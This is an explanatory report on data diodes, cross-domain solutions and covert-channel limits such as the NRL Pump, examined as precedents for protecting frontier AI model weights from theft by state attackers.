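# Data diodes and cross-domain solutions as precedents for protecting AI model weights

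## What a one-way link protects: secrecy or safety from attack

A data diode is a network link whose hardware can carry data in only one direction. Military and intelligence agencies use data diodes to bring material into classified networks without opening a path out. Nuclear plants use them in the opposite direction, to send readings out of a control system without letting commands in. Data diodes are one type of cross-domain solution. Cross-domain solutions are approved systems that move data between networks of different sensitivity, or give one user access to several such networks, under an enforced policy. In 2026, two designs applied these ideas to artificial intelligence, to keep foreign states from stealing the most capable models.

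A thief would want the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, because anyone with a copy can run the model. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the American research organization RAND (2024) drew on interviews with more than thirty experts to work out what it would take to protect them. A thief avoids the cost of training, which RAND cites as a reported $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. He needs only the model's architecture, which he may be able to infer from the weights, and the computing power to run it, which RAND put at under half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words). He can then use the model without its developer's restrictions or monitoring, which matters to states if future models have capabilities that bear on national security. RAND grades defenses by the attackers they can probably stop. Security Level 1 (SL1) protects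 against amateurs, SL2 against professionals making opportunistic attempts, SL3 against criminal syndicates and insiders, and SL4 against most standard operations by the leading state agencies. SL5 protects against the few operations to which the most capable states give top priority, and in 2024 RAND judged that nobody could yet reach that level.

### Air gaps, firewalls and diodes

RAND reached that judgment partly because off-the-shelf products and standard practice could not defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. The obvious response is to disconnect the system from the internet. A security domain is a set of systems under one security policy, such as a Secret network or the internet. When two domains are connected, the more sensitive one is called the high side and the less sensitive one the low side. An air gap is the absence of any network connection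 between two domains.

In theory, an attacker who cannot communicate with a machine cannot hack it. But people on the high side still need software updates, maps, intelligence feeds or training data, so someone carries them across on a USB drive. When staff do this every day, the air gap becomes a slow two-way link. Story and den Besten call carrying data this way cumbersome and insecure in *Implementing Data Diodes Using Commodity Hardware and Open Source Software* (2026), and RAND includes digital access to air-gapped networks among its 38 methods of attack.

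A firewall, the usual alternative to a diode, sits on a live connection and passes or blocks traffic according to rules. An administrator can write rules that allow traffic in only one direction, but those rules are software settings, so an intruder who exploits a vulnerability in the firewall can rewrite them to allow any traffic in either direction. States are the attackers most likely to know of such a vulnerability, because they buy or find zero-days, flaws that the vendor has not yet discovered or fixed. Story and den Besten add that AI is speeding up the discovery of zero-days, which could expose organizations that were once too unimportant to attack this way.

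A data diode's direction is fixed in hardware, so an attacker cannot reverse it by rewriting a software rule. In the common optical design, the receiving side has no working transmitter pointed back at the sender, so no command, even a privileged one, can send a signal back on that fiber. RAND's benchmark for SL4 rests on similar reasoning. At critical junctions, it no longer relies on software assurances and general-purpose hardware, and calls for the essential security assumptions to be implemented in hardware.

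A data diode physically guarantees only the direction in which data flows, so it will pass a virus as well as a weather report. Controlling which items may cross requires a guard, the part of a cross-domain solution that inspects each item and releases, alters or blocks it. Some cross-domain solutions are little more than a diode, while others put guards on traffic in both directions.

### Two models, two directions

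The argument that restricting the direction of data flow can by itself guarantee security comes from work that the MITRE Corporation did for the US Air Force in the 1970s. The Air Force wanted computers that users with different clearances could share, with proof that secrets would not leak between them. *Secure Computer Systems* (Bell and LaPadula, 1973) gave the first mathematical treatment, which later volumes refined. *Lattice-Based Access Control Models* (Sandhu, 1993), a tutorial, gives the clearest statement of the resulting rules.

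In the Bell-LaPadula model, subjects are running programs, and objects are files and other containers of information. Each subject and object has a secrecy label, written λ. The labels are ranked, with Top Secret above Secret, Secret above Confidential, and so on. Two rules govern access.

- No reading up: subject *s* may read object *o* only if λ(*s*) ≥ λ(*o*).
- No writing down: subject *s* may write to object *o* only if λ(*s*) ≤ λ(*o*).

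The first rule is familiar from paper files. Sandhu explains the second with an example. A user with Secret clearance edits a Secret file with a text editor that an uncleared colleague wrote. The editor works properly, but it also copies the file to a place where the colleague can read it. The first rule does not prevent this, because the program runs with the user's clearance and may read the file. The second rule blocks the copy, because a program running at Secret cannot write anything that an uncleared person may open. Under this model, users are trusted but programs are treated as potentially malicious, so a Secret user who wants to write an unclassified memo may log in at the lower level to do so.

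Because the model does not rely on programs being trustworthy, it suits a network under attack by a state. Its guarantee holds even if the attacker's code reaches the high side. As Story and den Besten put it, if information cannot leave a system, its secrets stay secret even when the system is compromised.

The access rules let data move from the low side to the high side but not back. A high-side program may read a low-side file but not write to it, and a low-side program may write to a high-side file but not read it. This one-way flow is equivalent to a diode pointing inward. Building it in hardware makes it awkward for a high-side program to read a low-side file, because requesting the file from a low-side server sends data down. Across a diode, the low side therefore has to push data up without being asked.

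None of this protects the high side from tampering. Sandhu notes the oddity that an unclassified program, barred from reading a Secret file, may still write to it and damage or destroy it. Some systems prevent this by letting programs write only at their own level. Kenneth Biba addressed the problem in MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977). One of his examples is a database of interstate transport routes. Many unimportant programs need to read it, but hardly anyone should be able to change it, because logistics programs depend on it in a national emergency. A single secrecy label cannot express both requirements. Biba gave subjects and objects a separate integrity label, graded by the harm that improper modification could do. With that label written ω, his strict integrity policy reverses both inequalities.

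- No reading down: subject *s* may read object *o* only if ω(*s*) ≤ ω(*o*).
- No writing up: subject *s* may write to object *o* only if ω(*s*) ≥ ω(*o*).

To prove this, suppose information travels through a chain of programs, each of which reads one object and writes the next. The first rule ensures that a program's integrity is no higher than that of the object it reads, and the second ensures that the object it writes has integrity no higher than the program's. Integrity therefore never rises along the chain, so nothing that starts in an untrusted file can reach a trusted one, however many steps there are. The same argument with the inequalities reversed proves the secrecy result.

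For a link between two domains, Biba's rules let data flow out of the trusted domain but not into it, so the diode now points outward. A reactor's control system can send temperatures to an office network, but nobody in the office, or on the internet behind it, can send a command back. The one-way devices discussed in US nuclear regulation are used this way.

Sandhu argues that the two models are not fundamentally different. Both allow information to move in only one direction through an ordered set of labels, and a system that can enforce one can enforce the other if someone relabels the levels. In hardware, this means a spy agency and a power station can buy the same diode and install it in opposite directions.

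### Import and export diodes

An import diode lets data into the protected network and nothing out; an export diode lets data out and nothing in.

| | Import diode | Export diode |
|---|---|---|
| Formal model | Bell-LaPadula (secrecy) | Biba (integrity) |
| What it lets through | Data from the low side to the high side: updates, documents, sensor feeds | Data from the protected network to the outside: readings, logs, alarms |
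| Attack it stops | Copying secrets out over the link, even with malware already inside | Sending commands or malware in over the link |
| Attack it leaves open | Malware and false data coming in | Disclosure of anything the sending side transmits, secrets included |

Each kind of diode leaves some attacks possible. Malware that enters through an import diode cannot send data back to its author over the link, so its author cannot steer it in response to what it finds. It can still delete or corrupt files, or follow instructions written in advance. An export diode does not stop data from leaving. If an intruder already has a program running inside the plant, perhaps delivered on a contractor's laptop, the diode will transmit everything that program can collect.

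A one-way link in either orientation does not protect against paths that avoid it, such as an insider with a storage device. The formal models also do not cover covert channels, which send information through something not meant to carry it. In Sandhu's example, a Secret program takes up and releases large amounts of a shared computer's memory while an unclassified program on the same machine watches how much is free. He reports that such channels can reach several million bits per second if nobody has worked to suppress them. Putting the two domains on separate machines with a diode between them removes the shared memory and processor that this method needs.

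### A network that holds weights

RAND's 2024 study covers theft of the weights but not their integrity, though it acknowledges that integrity matters too. If secrecy is the only goal, the table shows that the network needs an import diode. Training data, new code and users' questions could come in, but the weights could not leave over that link even if an attacker controlled every machine inside the network.

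But the model's answers could not leave either. Companies that train frontier models intend to sell access to them, and RAND assumes that such models must be available online, usually through an interface that accepts and returns text. Some work can be done behind a sealed boundary. One of RAND's options for SL3 lets engineers handle weights freely inside an isolated room with no working connections and no personal devices. That arrangement could not serve all of a company's customers, because RAND would admit at most 50 people to the room and concedes that the arrangement is costly and hard to scale.

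Reversing the diode makes matters worse, because an outbound diode would block the questions and let out the weights as well as the answers. Two diodes, one facing each way, would let the model answer questions again, but would also restore a two-way connection. Each diode would still enforce its own direction and provide a place to inspect traffic, but together they would no longer guarantee that the weights stay inside.

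The formal models show that this conflict is hard to avoid. In Sandhu's analysis, using one label for both secrecy and integrity blocks all information flow between levels. The usual remedy is to use separate labels, but that helps little here. The weight network is high on both scales and the open internet is low on both, so the secrecy rules forbid sending anything out, the integrity rules forbid taking anything in, and only an air gap satisfies both. Separate labels do permit imports from a source that is public but trustworthy, such as openly available software that a reliable party has checked, but they still don't permit sending an answer to a customer.

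Both literatures therefore contain exceptions. On the import side, Biba described a looser alternative, the ring policy, which lets a program read material of any integrity but requires it to check what it reads. On the export side, *Secure Computer Systems* (Bell, 1974) exempted "trustworthy subjects" from the rule against writing down, provided someone first showed that they would not leak. Sandhu describes the same exception as a sanitizing process, in which information may go from high to the sanitizer and from the sanitizer to low, but never directly from high to low. He rightly places such cases outside the normal framework, because the proof no longer covers them and secrecy depends on one particular program working correctly.

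For weights, the two exceptions also interact. With a strict import diode, malware on the high side could do damage but could not send the weights out. Once the model's answers are allowed out, the same malware might be able to hide pieces of the weights in them, so failing to keep malware out could also lead to the weights being stolen.

Frontier weights are harder to leak through a slow link than a one-page state secret because they run to terabytes, while a text answer is tiny. Another of RAND's options for SL3 exploits this difference with a server that has one interface that only accepts input and a second that returns output at no more than 400 kilobytes an hour. At that rate a terabyte would take nearly three centuries to leave. RAND advises assuming that a useful copy is at least ten times smaller than the stored weights, since a thief might keep only four bits of each number or take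 only part of the model. That would cut the time to under thirty years. The protection also depends heavily on how many outbound allowances exist. RAND suggests a quota of one gigabyte a month for each approved researcher, with perhaps 50 accounts. Together, those accounts could move a terabyte in twenty months, a rate far above the limit of 1 percent of the weights per year that RAND gives as an example in the same passage.

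RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some thought they were an extremely useful defense that would barely hinder legitimate work, while others thought they were ineffective and would seriously harm it. RAND's SL5 benchmark doesn't settle the matter. It calls for keeping weights on a completely isolated network "except for production use", which is when answers have to leave the network, and for further research on hardware that could serve a model without exposing its weights.

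## How a data diode is built and made reliable

Story and den Besten built a working data diode from ordinary network parts that cost about $70 on Amazon in spring 2025. Getting data across it intact was harder than building it, and takes up most of their paper, because the receiving machine can't send a request for missing data.

### The light path

Story and den Besten built their diode from two media converters and an optical splitter. A media converter is a small box that turns the electrical signals on an Ethernet cable into pulses of light, and back. It has a transmit port with a light source and a receive port with a light sensor. A normal link joins two converters with two fibers, each running from one converter's transmit port to the other's receive port. To make a diode, they left out the fiber that would carry light back.

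Without a return fiber, the sending converter receives no light and cannot complete the negotiation that Ethernet equipment performs before carrying data. Most modern converters also have a feature called Far End Fault. According to *data diode*, a set of build notes on GitHub, this feature makes a converter stop emitting light when it stops receiving any.

The splitter divides the light from the sender's transmit port between two outputs. One output leads to the receiver. The other loops back to the sender's receive port, so the converter detects its own signal and brings the link up.

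The only fiber on the receiving side ends at a sensor, which cannot emit light. The receiver's transmit port has no fiber attached, and Story and den Besten covered it with electrical tape. An attacker who took over the receiving computer could make its converter transmit, but the light would not reach the sending side. However, the light source under the tape still works, so anyone with physical access and a spare fiber could restore the return path.

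Gleeson and Donovan, two engineers at Australia's nuclear research organization, made a similar device from spare parts. In *Building and Breaking the Protection Provided by an Optical Data Diode*, they describe switching off speed negotiation and using a third transceiver, rather than a splitter, to supply the light that the sender needs to receive. They advise placing that transceiver on the sending side or powering it from there, because equipment shared with the receiving side could become a second channel.

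Builders prefer fiber to copper because they can more easily check that a fiber link is one-way. On older copper Ethernet, a builder can cut every pair of wires except the one that transmits, but the network chip may be able to swap the roles of the pairs, and nobody can tell from the outside whether it can. Newer copper standards send and receive on all pairs at once, so cutting pairs cannot make the link one-way. In an optical transceiver, the light source and the sensor are on separate circuits, which a builder can see by opening it.

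### What fails without a return path

Most network software relies on the Transmission Control Protocol (TCP), which needs traffic in both directions. The sender requests a connection, the receiver accepts, and the sender confirms. The receiver then acknowledges data as it arrives, and the sender retransmits any data that isn't acknowledged. Across a diode, the sender never receives a reply to its connection request, so it never sends the data.

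Address resolution fails as well. A computer that knows only its neighbor's network address has to broadcast a request for the matching hardware address and wait for a reply, which the diode blocks. Operators usually fix this by entering the receiver's hardware address on the sender by hand. Some programs avoid the problem by sending to a broadcast address, which every machine on that network segment accepts.

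Diode software uses the User Datagram Protocol (UDP) instead of TCP because UDP sends packets without a handshake or acknowledgments. UDP works over a one-way link but does not guarantee that packets arrive, or arrive in order. Sequence numbers let the receiver reorder packets and notice gaps, and a checksum, a short value computed from the data, lets it detect damage. On an ordinary network, the receiver can respond to an error by requesting another copy. Gleeson and Donovan point out that a checksum alone does not make delivery across a diode more reliable, since the receiver cannot make that request.

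The sender therefore has to include in advance whatever the receiver will need to repair the data. The crudest method is to send everything twice. Forward error correction adds less traffic, by sending repair data from which the receiver can calculate what is missing.

Suppose the sender has to deliver the numbers 4, 7 and 2. It also sends two repair numbers, the plain sum 4 + 7 + 2 = 13 and the weighted sum (1 × 4) + (2 × 7) + (3 × 2) = 24. If the 7 and the 2 go missing, the receiver still has the 4 and both repair numbers. Subtracting 4 from each repair number gives *x* + *y* = 9 and 2*x* + 3*y* = 20, where *x* and *y* are the missing numbers. The only solution is *x* = 7, *y* = 2. Any three of the five numbers are enough to recover the original three.

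UDPcast, an open-source program that Story and den Besten tested, applies the same idea to packets. In one setting, it adds 16 repair packets to each group of 128 data packets, which increases traffic by 12.5 percent. The receiver can rebuild the group from any 128 of the 144 packets, but not if more than 16 are lost. Bursts are therefore more dangerous than scattered losses. If 80 packets in a row are lost from one group, the receiver can't rebuild it, but if the sender interleaves packets from eight groups, the same burst takes only ten from each and the receiver recovers them all.

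### Where packets go missing

Early transfers failed often, even though two machines joined by a short fiber should lose almost no data. To find out why, Story and den Besten wrote a bare test program, with a core of 44 lines of Python, that did not repair losses. It recorded a fingerprint of every packet at both ends to show exactly which packets had vanished. They ran 10,000 trials for each configuration, each time sending one gigabit (125 megabytes) of random data and comparing checksums. They used a pair of Intel mini PCs running Linux and a pair of Apple Mac minis. An ordinary network cable also joined each pair so that the sender could control the receiver during tests, though such a cable would defeat the diode in a real installation.

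On Linux, 99.99 percent of the lost packets had reached the receiving computer but were discarded because the receiving program read them too slowly. The operating system holds incoming packets in a buffer until the program reads them, and discards new arrivals when the buffer is full. Linux allows an ordinary program a buffer of 213 kilobytes, which fills in less than two milliseconds at a gigabit per second. All other causes accounted for the loss of about one packet in 50 million, and those losses also came in bursts.

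Most remedies therefore change the receiving program or its settings. A single-threaded program stops reading from the network while it writes data to its output. At 500 megabits per second, 32.62 percent of transfers succeeded when a single thread did both jobs, and all succeeded when a second thread handled the writing. Larger packets also helped on Linux, because the program had fewer of them to process. On the Macs, the largest packets sometimes did worse.

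Enlarging the buffer helped most. With small packets and no speed limit on Linux, raising it from 213 kilobytes to 8.4 megabytes increased the success rate from 9.85 to 99.99 percent. With the larger buffer, none of the twelve combinations of speed and packet size that Story and den Besten tried failed more than once in 10,000 trials. Linux requires administrator rights for this change, and they mostly looked for fixes that work without those rights, partly because they have phones in mind. An organization that runs its own diode servers has the rights and can start with the larger buffer.

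Limiting the sending rate gives the receiver time to keep up, and it is essential on macOS, which discards outgoing packets that the network is not ready to take. But when a single thread did both jobs on Linux, transfers at 500 megabits per second failed far more often than transfers at full speed, contrary to earlier advice to slow down.

Story and den Besten then tested netcat, UDPcast, lidi and their own program, pydiode, on Linux. They needed administrator rights only to add the fixed address entry that UDPcast and lidi require. Netcat is a general-purpose network tool with no options for improving reliability. Lidi, from the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, uses forward error correction. Pydiode sends each run of 100 packets twice, so that it can survive a burst of up to 100 losses, and finishes with a checksum of the whole transfer.

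| Program | Success rate before tuning | Fastest setting with no failures in 10,000 trials | Average time for one gigabit |
|---|---|---|---|
| netcat | 93.89% | None found | 2.07 s, including a one-second wait at the end |
| UDPcast | 77–83% without error correction | 32 repair packets per 128, limited to 750 Mbit/s | 3.98 s |
| lidi | 99.29% with the default 2% repair data | 50% repair data | 1.61 s |
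| Bare test program | 99.95% at full speed | Second thread for writing, limited to 500 Mbit/s | 2.45 s |
| pydiode | 99.62% at full speed, sending once | Full speed, sending twice | 2.35 s |

Lidi's results show why a little error correction may not be enough. Lidi protects data in blocks of roughly 500 packets and by default adds about ten repair packets to each block. The transfers that failed at that setting had lost a median of 57 packets, probably close together. With 50 percent repair packets, or about 250 per block, lidi recovered every transfer that lost data. On the Macs, where any program can use the larger buffer, pydiode needed no duplication and averaged 1.65 seconds.

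Small differences between these success rates mean little, because the bare program at full speed failed 5 times in 10,000 in one experiment and 19 times in another with the same settings. Even 10,000 successes out of 10,000 rule out only failure rates above roughly 3 in 10,000. A terabyte is 8,000 gigabits, so a setting with a perfect score in these tests could still fail once or twice while carrying a terabyte. Large transfers therefore need a final checksum and some way to resend the damaged part.

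The programs also differ in how hard they are to audit for security flaws. Pydiode has 1,887 lines of code and UDPcast has 7,709. Lidi has 3,592 lines of its own, but it depends on other software that adds 887,355 more.

### Commercial diodes and the protocol break

Commercial products use the same optical principle but remove the unwanted parts instead of covering them. *OPSWAT Security Target* (Fernández Otero, 2024) describes a diode for evaluation under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for testing security products. The diode consists of two appliances, a blue one on the sending network and a red one on the receiving network. The blue appliance's optical modules lack the optics and circuitry needed to receive, and the red appliance's modules lack those needed to send. Each appliance has its own power source, which removes another electrical connection between them. A second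 fiber can carry a copy of the data in the same direction.

Both appliances run Linux, and the evaluation covers some of their software as well as the optical modules. Arbit (2025), a Danish manufacturer, limited its own evaluation to a single plug-in module, which has a light sensor but no light source or firmware. The module converts light into electrical signals without interpreting them. The evaluation excludes the servers on either side, so the one-way guarantee does not depend on their software.

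Buyers still need those servers, because most of their applications use TCP. The standard solution is a pair of proxies, one on each side of the diode, each standing in for the machine on the other side. *Toward Safe Integration of Legacy SCADA Systems in the Smart Grid* (Chan and Zhou, 2022) explains how the proxies imitate a TCP connection, and the OPSWAT product follows much the same sequence. Suppose an organization wants to bring a software update into a protected network.

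1. The file server on the low side opens a TCP connection to a proxy on its own side. The proxy completes the handshake as though it were the destination.
2. The server sends the file in pieces and the proxy acknowledges them. If a piece goes missing on this stretch, TCP retransmits it as usual.
3. The sending side strips off the TCP headers and network addresses and repackages the contents for the diode. Products may add encryption or forward error correction at this point.
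4. The receiving side reassembles the contents and passes them to a second proxy.
5. The second proxy opens a new TCP connection to the destination and delivers the file. The destination's acknowledgments go no further than this proxy.

This is a protocol break, in which one connection ends, only the content crosses, and another connection begins. It hides the sending network's addresses from the receiving side and stops an attacker from passing malformed headers through to the destination. The file itself crosses unchanged. The Hague Security Delta's *Understanding the Strategic and Technical Significance of Technology for Security* (2021), a Dutch study of the diode market, is therefore wrong to claim that a protocol break ensures the data contains no malware. The receiving proxy also has to process whatever arrives, so an attacker could exploit any flaws in the proxy.

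In this arrangement, an acknowledgment confirms only that the data reached the first proxy, whereas in an ordinary transfer it confirms that the data reached the destination machine. If the fiber link then loses part of the file, or the destination's disk is full, the file server still records a successful transfer. With an import diode, only people on the high side can see that data is missing, and they cannot report it over the link.

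Fernández Otero states that the one-way function does not guarantee delivery and leaves that to the proxies. The sending proxy numbers the data so that the receiving proxy can report losses. The sending proxy can also resend data, but it receives no signal through the diode when something is missing. OPSWAT nevertheless advertises "assured delivery with no data loss" for its Unidirectional Security Gateway. As Story and den Besten note, vendors do not publish reliability data for their products, so buyers cannot compare such claims with the results for free software.

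### Speeds and prices

Commercial diodes are much faster than the gigabit link in these experiments, according to their makers. Arbit (2022) puts a full server on each side of a fiber running at 10 gigabits per second. NATO's catalogue entry *Fort Fox Hardware Data Diode V3* lists 1- and 10-gigabit versions of the Dutch Sentyron diode. OPSWAT's evaluated design allows for optical modules of up to 25 gigabits per second.

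At the top of the range, Owl Cyber Defense's *Next Gen High Speed Data Diode Solutions* (2025) claims file transfers at up to 100 gigabits per second. Patton offered for pre-order a plug-in module that reaches the same total through four separate 25-gigabit channels, with delivery expected in April 2026. Garland Technology sells a 100-gigabit diode without software, for uses such as sending copies of network traffic to monitoring tools, and says it costs less than software-based diodes. These are advertised rates, and a buyer's actual rate also depends on the proxies, the repair data and how quickly the receiving server empties its buffer.

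A terabyte crosses a diode in a little over 13 minutes at a full 10 gigabits per second, and in 80 seconds at 100 gigabits per second. These speeds are high enough to bring large datasets into a protected AI cluster, but an export diode running at them would not meaningfully slow the theft of model weights.

Public price estimates are old. The Hague Security Delta gives a range of €30,000 to €150,000, which it attributes to Owl Cyber Defense, but the range goes back to a 2012 magazine article. Its other figure comes from an interview with the Dutch company Fox-IT, which estimated around 2019 that the cheapest certified configuration would cost €15,000. Story and den Besten put the price of some commercial products above $100,000, based partly on the same magazine article.

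Commercial diodes cost more than the $70 version mainly because the buyer gets more than the optics: servers, proxies for particular applications, support and, in many cases, a government-recognized evaluation, which the Hague Security Delta describes as lengthy and expensive. Installation takes up to two days and requires specialist skills. Cheaper diodes often lack official approval, and some of the security professionals the study cites consider them untrustworthy. The owner of the $70 version has to write or configure the software, test it on the machines that will run it, and make sure nobody removes the tape.

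## Starlight and the NRL Pump: bringing data into classified networks

In the 1990s, defense laboratories in Australia and the United States developed ways to bring data into classified networks without letting secrets out. Route Fifty's *Network security's one-way data street* (2005) gives the example of an analyst who wants to use material from NIPRNet, the US military's unclassified network, in a report on SIPRNet, its Secret network. An import diode can carry the material to SIPRNet but blocks the analyst's search request for it. Australia's Starlight system solved this by giving the user's keyboard a separate path to the less classified network.

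### Keystrokes down, screens up

Mark Anderson, Starlight's principal inventor, devised it in 1992 at the Australian defense laboratory now called DST Group. According to DST Group's *Starlight*, the laboratory licensed the technology to the Tenix Group in 1996, and more than 4,500 devices were in daily use around the world by October 2002. Anderson, North and colleagues (1996) explained in *Starlight* that one product, the Interactive Link, attaches to ordinary workstations and PCs on classified networks. It consists of a keyboard switch on the user's desk and a data diode that sits between the two networks and that many users can share. Route Fifty put the price of the diode at $30,000.

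The US National Information Assurance Partnership's *Validation Report Tenix Interactive Link* (2005) describes how someone on the high side operates a session on the low side.

1. The user presses the LOW button on the front of the keyboard switch, and an indicator confirms the change.
2. The switch sends keystrokes and mouse movements to the low-side network instead of the user's workstation.
3. A low-side server feeds them to the application that the user is operating.
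4. The server packages the application's screen output and sends it up through the diode, without acknowledgment.
5. A high-side server forwards the output to the user's workstation, which displays it in a window beside the classified ones.

The user can then copy text from the low-side window into a classified document. Pressing the HIGH button reconnects the keyboard to the workstation.

Ordinary remote-display software needs traffic in both directions. In the X Window System, for example, a program on one machine draws on another machine's screen and receives replies from it. The US patent on Starlight, *Method and means for interconnecting different security level networks*, describes how to display windows across a one-way diode. An imitation screen on the low side supplies the replies, and an imitation program on the high side draws the real window from the data that comes through the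 diode. The TCP proxies in commercial diodes work the same way.

### What the Interactive Link has to trust

Keystrokes typed in LOW mode travel from a classified workplace to a less classified network, so the Interactive Link as a whole is not one-way. It relies on the Bell-LaPadula distinction between trusted users and untrusted programs. The switch must pass on what the user types while blocking anything a program on the workstation tries to send.

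The evaluation expresses this goal as noninterference, which means that two copies of the system given the same low-side inputs must produce identical low-side outputs, whatever happens on the high side. Keystrokes typed in LOW mode count as low-side inputs.

To meet this goal, the buyer has to trust the diode, which is pure hardware, and part of the keyboard switch. The evaluators drew the security boundary around two of the switch's four functional blocks, the ones that read the keyboard and mouse and direct their data. The other two blocks, which communicate with the workstation and the low-side network, are outside the boundary. Both connections are two-way because keyboards, computers and networks exchange setup signals, so the trusted blocks have to stop malware on the workstation from reaching the low side through the switch.

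The keyboard could also release classified characters onto the low-side network if it still held them in its memory when the user pressed LOW. The evaluators tried several keyboards, and all emptied their memory well within the required time. But the evaluators tested them only from the outside, so buyers have to judge the risk of whichever model they use.

Finally, the user must be honest and careful enough to stop typing secrets before pressing LOW. The patent recommends putting the indicator on the switch itself, since someone could tamper with a remote one. It also describes a more convenient version in which software on the workstation sends the switch a request to change mode, for example when the cursor enters a low-side window. However, it warns that this makes accidental and malicious transfers easier. The product the US evaluated used physical buttons.

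In return, nobody has to trust the workstation, the two servers or their software to keep high-side data secret. According to the National Information Assurance Partnership, misconfiguring that software could make the system useless but could not expose high-side data. The evaluation did not consider whether someone on the low side could corrupt high-side data or disrupt the service, and an import diode does not prevent either attack.

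DST Group says the Interactive Link received the highest Common Criteria rating, Evaluation Assurance Level 7, in 2005, but the US report on the complete device lists it at level 5. DST Group may mean the diode alone, which the National Information Assurance Partnership covered in a separate report dated eleven days later, *Validation Report Tenix Interactive Link Data Diode Device* (2005).

### Sandia's link and the missing reply

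Sandia, a US national laboratory, developed its one-way link for arms control. According to Sandia's *One-way network link keeps systems secure*, Curt Nilsen, an engineering manager, was working on ways to monitor materials remotely and wanted people on both classified and unclassified computers to have access to unclassified readings. His device was an optical link with special protocols to make delivery reliable. Nilsen said data could flow backward only if the photodetector at the receiving end began emitting light.

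A summer student using an early version over a serial port needed more speed, so Nilsen's team moved to network cards that ran at 155 megabits per second. Ron Mraz learned of the technology through the vendor of those cards. He licensed it in 1998 for his company, Owl Computing Technologies, and later obtained exclusive rights.

Researchers at the Australian laboratory found the missing return path a nuisance mainly when they tried to automate transfers. *Secure Database Data Transfer with Starlight* (Das, Williams and Chase, 1999) describes how they copied data from an unclassified database to a classified one. For a one-off question, a user typed a query in a low-side window, and the answer came through the diode as a file. For regular updates, the administrators of the two databases set up matching "contracts" in advance. The low-side contract held a query and a schedule, and the high-side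 contract held the command for adding the results to the classified database.

To detect failures, they proposed checksums, numbered files and a dummy file sent every minute, whose absence would reveal a broken link. An administrator on the high side would then have to ask the sending site to resend the missing file and, if order mattered, every file after it.

Stevens (1999), in *An Implementation of an Optical Data Diode*, automated more of this for email and file transfer. His low-side software gave each item a serial number and kept a record of it. A high-side program listed the numbers of missing or damaged items, and a second low-side program resent those items. A person still had to carry the list to the low side, but nobody had to work out which packets were missing.

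Das and colleagues concluded that the lack of even a slow return channel severely limited automation. They suggested adding one to Starlight but conceded that security might rule it out. They also noted security concerns about a device with such a channel that the US Naval Research Laboratory (NRL) was already working on.

### How an acknowledgment leaks

Kang and Moskowitz (1993) introduced the NRL Pump in *A Pump for Rapid, Reliable, Secure Communication* to make transfers into a high-side system reliable. They considered letting the high side read messages from a buffer on the low side, which Bell-LaPadula permits, but the low side could not tell when the high side had read a message, so it might delete one too early. The high side would also have to keep checking the buffer, which would waste computing time if done too often and slow the transfer if done too rarely.

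Acknowledgments solve the reliability problem but create a covert channel, even if each one confirms only that a message arrived. The high side can affect when an acknowledgment arrives, so malware there can encode data in the timing.

If malware controls both sides of an ordinary link with a buffer in the middle, the high side can send data to the low side through the timing of acknowledgments. The high-side malware first stops removing messages until the buffer is full. From then on, the low side receives an acknowledgment for a new message only when the high side makes room for it. The high-side malware can make room after 1 millisecond to signal a 0, or after 2 milliseconds to signal a 1.

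To find the capacity of this channel, Kang and Moskowitz count how many different sequences of signals fit into a given time. Let *N*(*k*) be the number that take exactly *k* milliseconds. The last signal took either 1 or 2 milliseconds, so

*N*(*k*) = *N*(*k* − 1) + *N*(*k* − 2).

This is the Fibonacci recurrence. Its solutions grow by a factor of about 1.618 per millisecond. The base-2 logarithm of 1.618 is 0.69, so the channel carries 0.69 bits per millisecond, or about 690 bits per second. Using more than two delays increases the capacity, up to a limit of 1 bit per millisecond. In general, the worst case is 1/*O* bits per unit of time, where *O* is the fixed time an acknowledgment takes when the buffer has room.

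### The Pump algorithm

The Pump sits between the two sides and handles each message as follows.

1. The low side sends a message, and the Pump stores it in a buffer that holds *n* messages.
2. The Pump waits for a random time and then sends the low side an acknowledgment.
3. Separately, the Pump delivers the message to the high side. It resends the message if necessary and deletes it only when the high side acknowledges it.
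4. The Pump measures how long the high side took to acknowledge each of the last *m* messages and uses their average to set the random delays for new ones.

The low side's average wait should match the high side's average response time, *H*. If the low side received acknowledgments faster than the high side processed messages, the buffer would fill and reopen the covert channel. If it received them more slowly, the high side would sit idle. The Pump therefore sets the average random delay to

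*A* = *H* − *O* − *qs*,

where *q* is the probability that the buffer is full and *s* is the average wait for a space when it is. The low side's total average wait is then *A* + *O* + *qs*, which equals *H*. If the high side takes 10 milliseconds on average, the fixed overhead is 1 millisecond and the buffer is never full, the random delays average 9 milliseconds.

Without malware, this barely slows traffic, because the low side could not keep sending messages faster than the high side processed them. A fixed cap on the acknowledgment rate could also limit the leak, but it would slow legitimate traffic.

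The moving average weakens any signal the high side sends. If *m* is 100 and the high side takes 100 milliseconds to answer one message after answering the others in 10, the average rises from 10 to 10.9 milliseconds. The low side's expected wait also rises by 0.9 milliseconds, but the random delays still vary by many milliseconds from one message to the next.

Kang and Moskowitz draw the delays from an exponential distribution, which has no upper limit and makes longer delays increasingly rare. If the delays had a known maximum, the high side could send a clear signal by stalling for longer than that. In practice, the Pump would have to cap the delays, but the cap could be far above the average.

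### How much can still leak

Malware can still try to fill the buffer and send signals as before. The high side first answers *m* messages as quickly as possible, which lowers the average and speeds up the low side. It then stalls long enough for the buffer to fill, and sends one signal. Kang and Moskowitz calculate that each signal takes at least 2*m* + 1 times as long as the shortest signal on an unprotected link.

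The high side could instead keep the buffer full and signal continuously. But the earlier stall raised the average, so the low side now sends slowly, and the high side has to wait about *m* time units before each signal or the buffer will empty.

The high side can also ignore the buffer and manipulate the average itself, so the low side must infer the change from many noisy acknowledgments. Kang and Moskowitz could not fully analyze this attack. A large change in the average would be easier to detect but take longer to produce, and they "feel" that one bit per *m* time units remains a valid limit. They also did not expect combining attacks to do much better.

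Provided that the average covers at least as many messages as the buffer holds, they put the worst case at

1/(*nO*) bits per unit of time,

which is *n* times lower than for an unprotected link. With an overhead of 1 millisecond and a buffer for 100 messages, the limit falls from 1,000 to 10 bits per second. It is an informed estimate rather than a full proof, because it depends partly on their judgment about attacks on the average.

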